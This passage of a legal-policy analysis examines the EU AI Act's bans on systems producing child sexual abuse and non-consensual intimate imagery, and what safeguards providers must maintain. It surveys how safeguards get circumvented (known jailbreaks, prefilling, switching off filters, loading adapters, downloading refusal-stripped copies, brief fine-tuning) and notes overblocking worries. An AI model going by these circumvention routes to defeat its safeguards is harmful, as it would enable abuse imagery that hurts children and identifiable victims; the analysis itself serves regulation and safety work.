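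The EU ban therefore requires nothing of developers whose models only write text. A developer could release such a model that writes abusive stories and attack manuals on request without breaking either ban, though other laws might apply. The EU ban matters for the many general-purpose models that can also produce pictures. It is also the first law in this area to specify how far a developer must anticipate what users will do to a model, so legislators could copy its approach for text.

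### What counts as an adequate safeguard

The regulation explains its test in recital 12, part of the reasoning that precedes the articles. Recitals are not binding on their own, but authorities and courts use them to interpret the articles, as *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* notes.

Under recital 12, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and also "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of prohibited output. A developer who copies the best competitor's safeguards therefore still falls short if they do not work on its own system. The recital is more lenient than the article it explains, which requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the outcome. A sufficient reduction is enough under the recital, which gives no figure for it.

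The recital's examples of safeguards include data cleaning, refusal training, filters on prompts and outputs, usage restrictions, abuse detection and ways to report illegal content. Only data cleaning and refusal training change the weights. The others depend on a company running the system, or on users leaving the filters on and obeying the licence. William Fry suggests that a provider relying on contract terms alone would struggle to show its safeguards were adequate.

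When someone gets round a safeguard after release, the provider should take corrective measures that are reasonable given its method of distribution, "such as open-source releases". This gives developers of open-weight models some leeway. A company that hosts an image generator can block a new jailbreak within hours, but the developer of a downloadable one can only publish a corrected version and ask hosting sites to remove the old one.

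This could reward developers for giving up control, the riskier choice, because they would then have less to correct. Although the recital does not say so outright, the better reading is that such developers must do more before release, because the safeguards required under the regulation depend on the specific system.

### Jailbreaks, adapters and fine-tuning

In the article, the phrase "significant technical modification" helps determine whether a system falls under the ban. In the recital, it limits the circumvention a provider must guard against to what is reasonably foreseeable "without significant technical modification".

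The new provisions do not define "significant technical modification". The AI Act does define "substantial modification", which concerns changes that a provider did not plan for when it assessed whether its system complied with the Act, but lawmakers did not use that term here. "Significant" might refer to the user's effort, to how much of the model changes, or to how much its behaviour changes. The choice among these readings makes no difference for prompts or extensive retraining, but it matters for nearly everything in between.

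| What the user does | User's effort | Change to the weights | Must the original provider guard against it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a known jailbreak | Very low | None | Yes |
| Prefills the answer | Very low | None | Almost certainly |
| Switches off a separate filter | Very low | None | Probably |
| Loads someone else's adapter | Very low | Small, in a separate file | Unclear |
| Downloads a copy with its refusals removed | Very low | Small, made by someone else | Unclear |
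| Fine-tunes the model briefly | Low to moderate | Small | Unclear, probably not |
| Retrains it extensively on new material | High | Large | No |

A jailbreak is the easiest case, because a prompt doesn't modify the model. The provider can foresee a jailbreak that people already share. A new one is harder to foresee, but the provider's duty to correct misuse applies once somebody reports it.

Prefilling also leaves the model unchanged. It would matter under this ban if an agreeable opening led a model that produces both text and pictures to draw something it would otherwise refuse to. A provider might argue that using special software to write the model's side of the conversation is a technical modification, but it would be hard to call that significant.

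A user can often switch off a separate filter by changing a setting or deleting a line of code. Regulators would probably consider this technical modification too minor to be significant. If so, the developer of a downloadable generator cannot rely on such a filter and has to build the protection into the weights.

Adapters are the hardest case and probably the most important, because so many people use modified image generators to make synthetic CSAM. Loading an adapter takes a few clicks, so the modification is trivial if measured by the user's effort. But the adapter contains the results of someone else's training, perhaps on abuse images the original developer never had. It would be harsh to hold the developer responsible for an ability that a stranger added.

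One solution would be to hold an adapter's maker responsible if the adapter teaches the model something new, and to have the original developer share the responsibility if it only brings out what the model could already do, as an adapter that merely removes refusals does. The article's reference to a system's "training" and "capabilities" gives this reading some support. In practice, the two cases would often be difficult to tell apart. Creţu and colleagues' fine-tuning falls between them, because it taught the filtered models about children but not how to combine that concept with others.

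The same question arises for copies of a model whose refusals somebody has already removed. A person who downloads such a copy doesn't modify the model. Whether the original developer should have guarded against this depends on whether regulators consider the download or the work of removing the refusals.

Brief fine-tuning by the user is more likely to count as significant, because it changes the weights and can transform the model's behaviour. Creţu and colleagues needed only 16 minutes on one graphics processor to undo most of the effect of their filter. If changes on that scale did not count as significant, no safeguard yet demonstrated would make a capable open-weight image generator lawful, yet the recital's allowance for open-source releases suggests that lawmakers expected some of them to remain legal.

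On that reading, a provider would have to deal with jailbreaks but would not have to measure how much fine-tuning its safeguards can withstand, even though fine-tuning is the most effective attack. Filtering would still help a provider comply if it made prohibited output hard to reach by prompting alone, but output that can be reached in 9 to 12 tries would not meet that standard.

The European Commission published draft guidelines on the bans on 2 December 2026 and is taking comments until 8 January 2027. The final version could settle some of these cases, although only the courts can give a binding interpretation.

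### Is a file of weights an AI system?

The new bans apply to AI systems, which the AI Act treats separately from models. The amended Act, in a marked-up version from Osborne Clarke (2026), applies to companies that place "AI systems" or "general-purpose AI models" on the market. The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that developers can integrate into a variety of downstream systems, as quoted by the law firm Paul, Weiss. According to a recital in the original Act, a model becomes a system once someone adds further components, such as a user interface.

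A website where people type a prompt and receive a picture is clearly a system. So is a program that people install themselves, if it includes the model and a way to use it. A bare file of weights may not be one. That would leave a large gap, because people share most open-weight models and adapters as bare files.

Alexandersson (2026), writing for a Swedish digital-rights group in *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa*, says it is not obvious that the ban covers the distribution of weights in the same way as a finished system. He also says that someone who makes an adapter for undressing people is the provider of a banned system and may not share it in the EU. Both statements can be true only if an adapter made for abuse counts as a system and an ordinary file of weights does not. A court might well draw that distinction, since the adapter has no other use, but it is not in the Act's text. The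 Act's exemption for open-source systems does not protect the adapter's maker, because it excludes banned practices.

Some tools on hosting sites already include an interface. Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*, reports that a European watchdog found seven of nine leading image tools on Hugging Face would undress a woman in response to a plain prompt. Only 3% had any moderation. Such a tool needs no modification to do this, so its provider would have little defence under the companion ban if the tool counts as a system and the woman is identifiable.

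*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. These separate powers enforce the Act's rules for models and do not extend the new bans from systems to weights.

### Responsibility for a modified copy

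Suppose the developer of Heron releases a version that generates images. A stranger trains an adapter for making abuse images and sells access to the result through a website. The stranger has broken the ban, because they are now the provider of a system whose purpose is to make CSAM. Heron's developer has broken it too only if the original release also met the two conditions for general systems, in which case both providers are responsible.

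The AI Act has clearer rules for some other kinds of modification. If a company changes another company's product in certain ways that make it a high-risk system, such as one for screening job applicants, the Act no longer treats the original provider as the provider of that specific system. The new bans have no equivalent rule.

The Commission's 2025 guidelines treat someone who modifies a general-purpose model as its provider in some cases, but only for the modification, as Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains. The guidelines suggest a rough threshold of one-third of the computing used to train the original model. That would be a poor test for dangerous fine-tuning, because O'Brien and colleagues' longest attack on their biology filter used about 1/1,800 as many tokens as pretraining. An attacker could fine-tune roughly 600 times as much before reaching the threshold.

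A hobbyist who gives away a modified copy might escape the ban on providers, because the AI Act counts supplying a system as making it available on the market only if it happens "in the course of a commercial activity". A company that gives away a model to attract customers meets that condition, since the activity can be commercial even if nobody pays for the model.

People who use a system at home are also largely outside the ban. It covers use only when the user intends to make the prohibited material, so generating an image by accident is not a breach. William Fry adds that the Act exempts individuals from its obligations when they use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes. The Hungarian jurist Áron Badinszky agrees in Infostart's *Szakértő* (2026). Alexandersson disagrees, saying that a person who makes such images on a home computer is breaking the Act directly.

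William Fry's argument is stronger because it relies on an explicit exclusion in the Act. Alexandersson himself expects national criminal law to deal with most private users. In practice, a person who downloads a model, removes its safeguards and uses it alone risks criminal prosecution rather than action by the AI regulator.

### Enforcement since 2 December

Violations can lead to fines of up to €35 million or, for a company, 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. William Fry notes that small and medium-sized companies face the lower of the two figures. A small firm with a turnover of €2 million would therefore risk at most €140,000, which may be a modest sum for a profitable nudification site.

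National authorities enforce the bans together with the AI Office, which is part of the Commission. The AI Office has sole responsibility for certain systems built on general-purpose models or embedded in very large platforms. Anyone can complain to these authorities or go to court. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* also reports that the Commission used the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to stop such apps from spreading. As tv3.lt's *ES uždraudė DI sistemas, kurios be žmonių sutikimo kuria seksualizuotas klastotes* points out, these requests could lead to an investigation but do not establish that any company broke the law.

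The enforcement system is still incomplete. Attack of the Fanboy's *The EU is banning nudify apps starting in December* (June 2026) relays a warning from Tech Policy Press that many national authorities might lack the legal powers to enforce the rules. The AI Office's procedure for cases about AI systems was still a draft when the Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) commented on it. Enforcement can also involve many bodies within one country. Ireland has one coordinating office and 15 supervising authorities.

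In *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, Mantzarlis (2026) found that nine of the ten most-visited nudification sites were still accessible in Germany and Italy on the first day of the ban. The sites had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. At least two of them sent photographs to a model they labelled as Qwen, an open-weight model from Alibaba. This fits the difficulty with modified copies, because the sites' operators are obvious targets for regulators but Alibaba's responsibility is much less clear.

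The investigation tested ten sites with a realistic AI-generated picture to avoid using a real person's photograph. None rejected it because of its content, and six showed a nude result for free. This is good evidence that the sites have weak safeguards, but it does not prove a breach, because the companion ban protects only identifiable people and the picture showed nobody identifiable. Mantzarlis concludes that regulators will need either a full view of how the sites process pictures or a legal way to test them with real images donated for the purpose.

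Tests for CSAM are harder still, because Recital 13 says the ban should not prevent legitimate compliance testing only where national law recognises a defence for it. The EU text does not create a power like Britain's to authorise testers. A developer who has to show that its safeguards "demonstrably" work may therefore be allowed to run the most direct test in some countries but not in others.

### Objections to the ban

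Some critics think the rules protect victims too little. Belén Luna Sanz, a digital-rights advocate, argues that requiring the victim to be identifiable makes it harder to complain, and the researcher Silvia Semenzin wants the person who made an image to prove consent, according to Attack of the Fanboy. Under the regulation, systems intended for intimate images should include a reliable way to collect and demonstrate consent, which partly addresses Semenzin's concern. Neither objection applies to the ban on CSAM, because consent is irrelevant there and the child can be fictional.

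Alexandersson, by contrast, expects companies to block too much lawful material because the fines are so large, and governments to extend the same controls to other content later. He also thinks people may switch to less restricted models from anonymous developers abroad.

The lawmakers answer in recital 14 that the bans are narrow and that providers of general systems need only take reasonable and adequate measures. Under recital 12, providers may still develop the technical ability to generate images. Michael McNamara, who helped steer the law through the European Parliament, defended the ban on nudification systems by arguing that they humiliate people, mostly women and children, at scale and for profit. AlgorithmWatch (2026), a group that studies the social effects of automated systems, had also supported a ban because national laws on digital sexual violence vary widely.

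The narrow wording is a reasonable answer to the fear of a ban on image generators. It is less convincing about overblocking, because a company facing a large fine and an undefined standard has good reason to be cautious. Such caution can make models worse at drawing harmless subjects, as Creţu and colleagues' filter did with playgrounds and mothers. The lawmakers have no good answer to the point about anonymous developers, since nobody can fine a developer they can't identify.

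### A duty compared with a certificate

The EU rule and a certificate of absence require a developer to establish different things. The resistance claim covers every change an attacker has the resources to make, and it requires a stated limit on harm. The EU rule covers only reasonably foreseeable misuse, which probably excludes most fine-tuning, and it uses the words "sufficiently reduce" instead of a stated limit. A developer could meet that standard with a model whose safeguards brief fine-tuning would remove.

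Compliance also does not establish that the training data contained no abuse images (the data claim) or that nobody can recover one from the weights (the weights claim). Data cleaning is one of the safeguards a provider can use, but the ban does not require proof of either claim. A company with clean data could still break the ban if its model readily combined lawful concepts into prohibited pictures.

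The duty improves on a voluntary certificate because it applies to developers who would never ask for one, requires corrections after release, and becomes stricter as safeguards improve. Its main weakness is that nobody has to check a general image generator against the ban before release. Buyers therefore can't see whether it passed, and a regulator may first examine the safeguards after someone has already misused the system.

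A certificate for the test claim could supply some of the evidence the duty requires. An independent tester could report how often known jailbreaks worked, whether a user could switch off the filter, and what happened when testers loaded common kinds of adapter. Regulators could also define "significant technical modification" measurably, such as training for more than a set time on one processor. The limit would determine which models pass. Creţu and colleagues' 16-minute attack would count against a developer under a one-hour limit but not under a ten-minute one.
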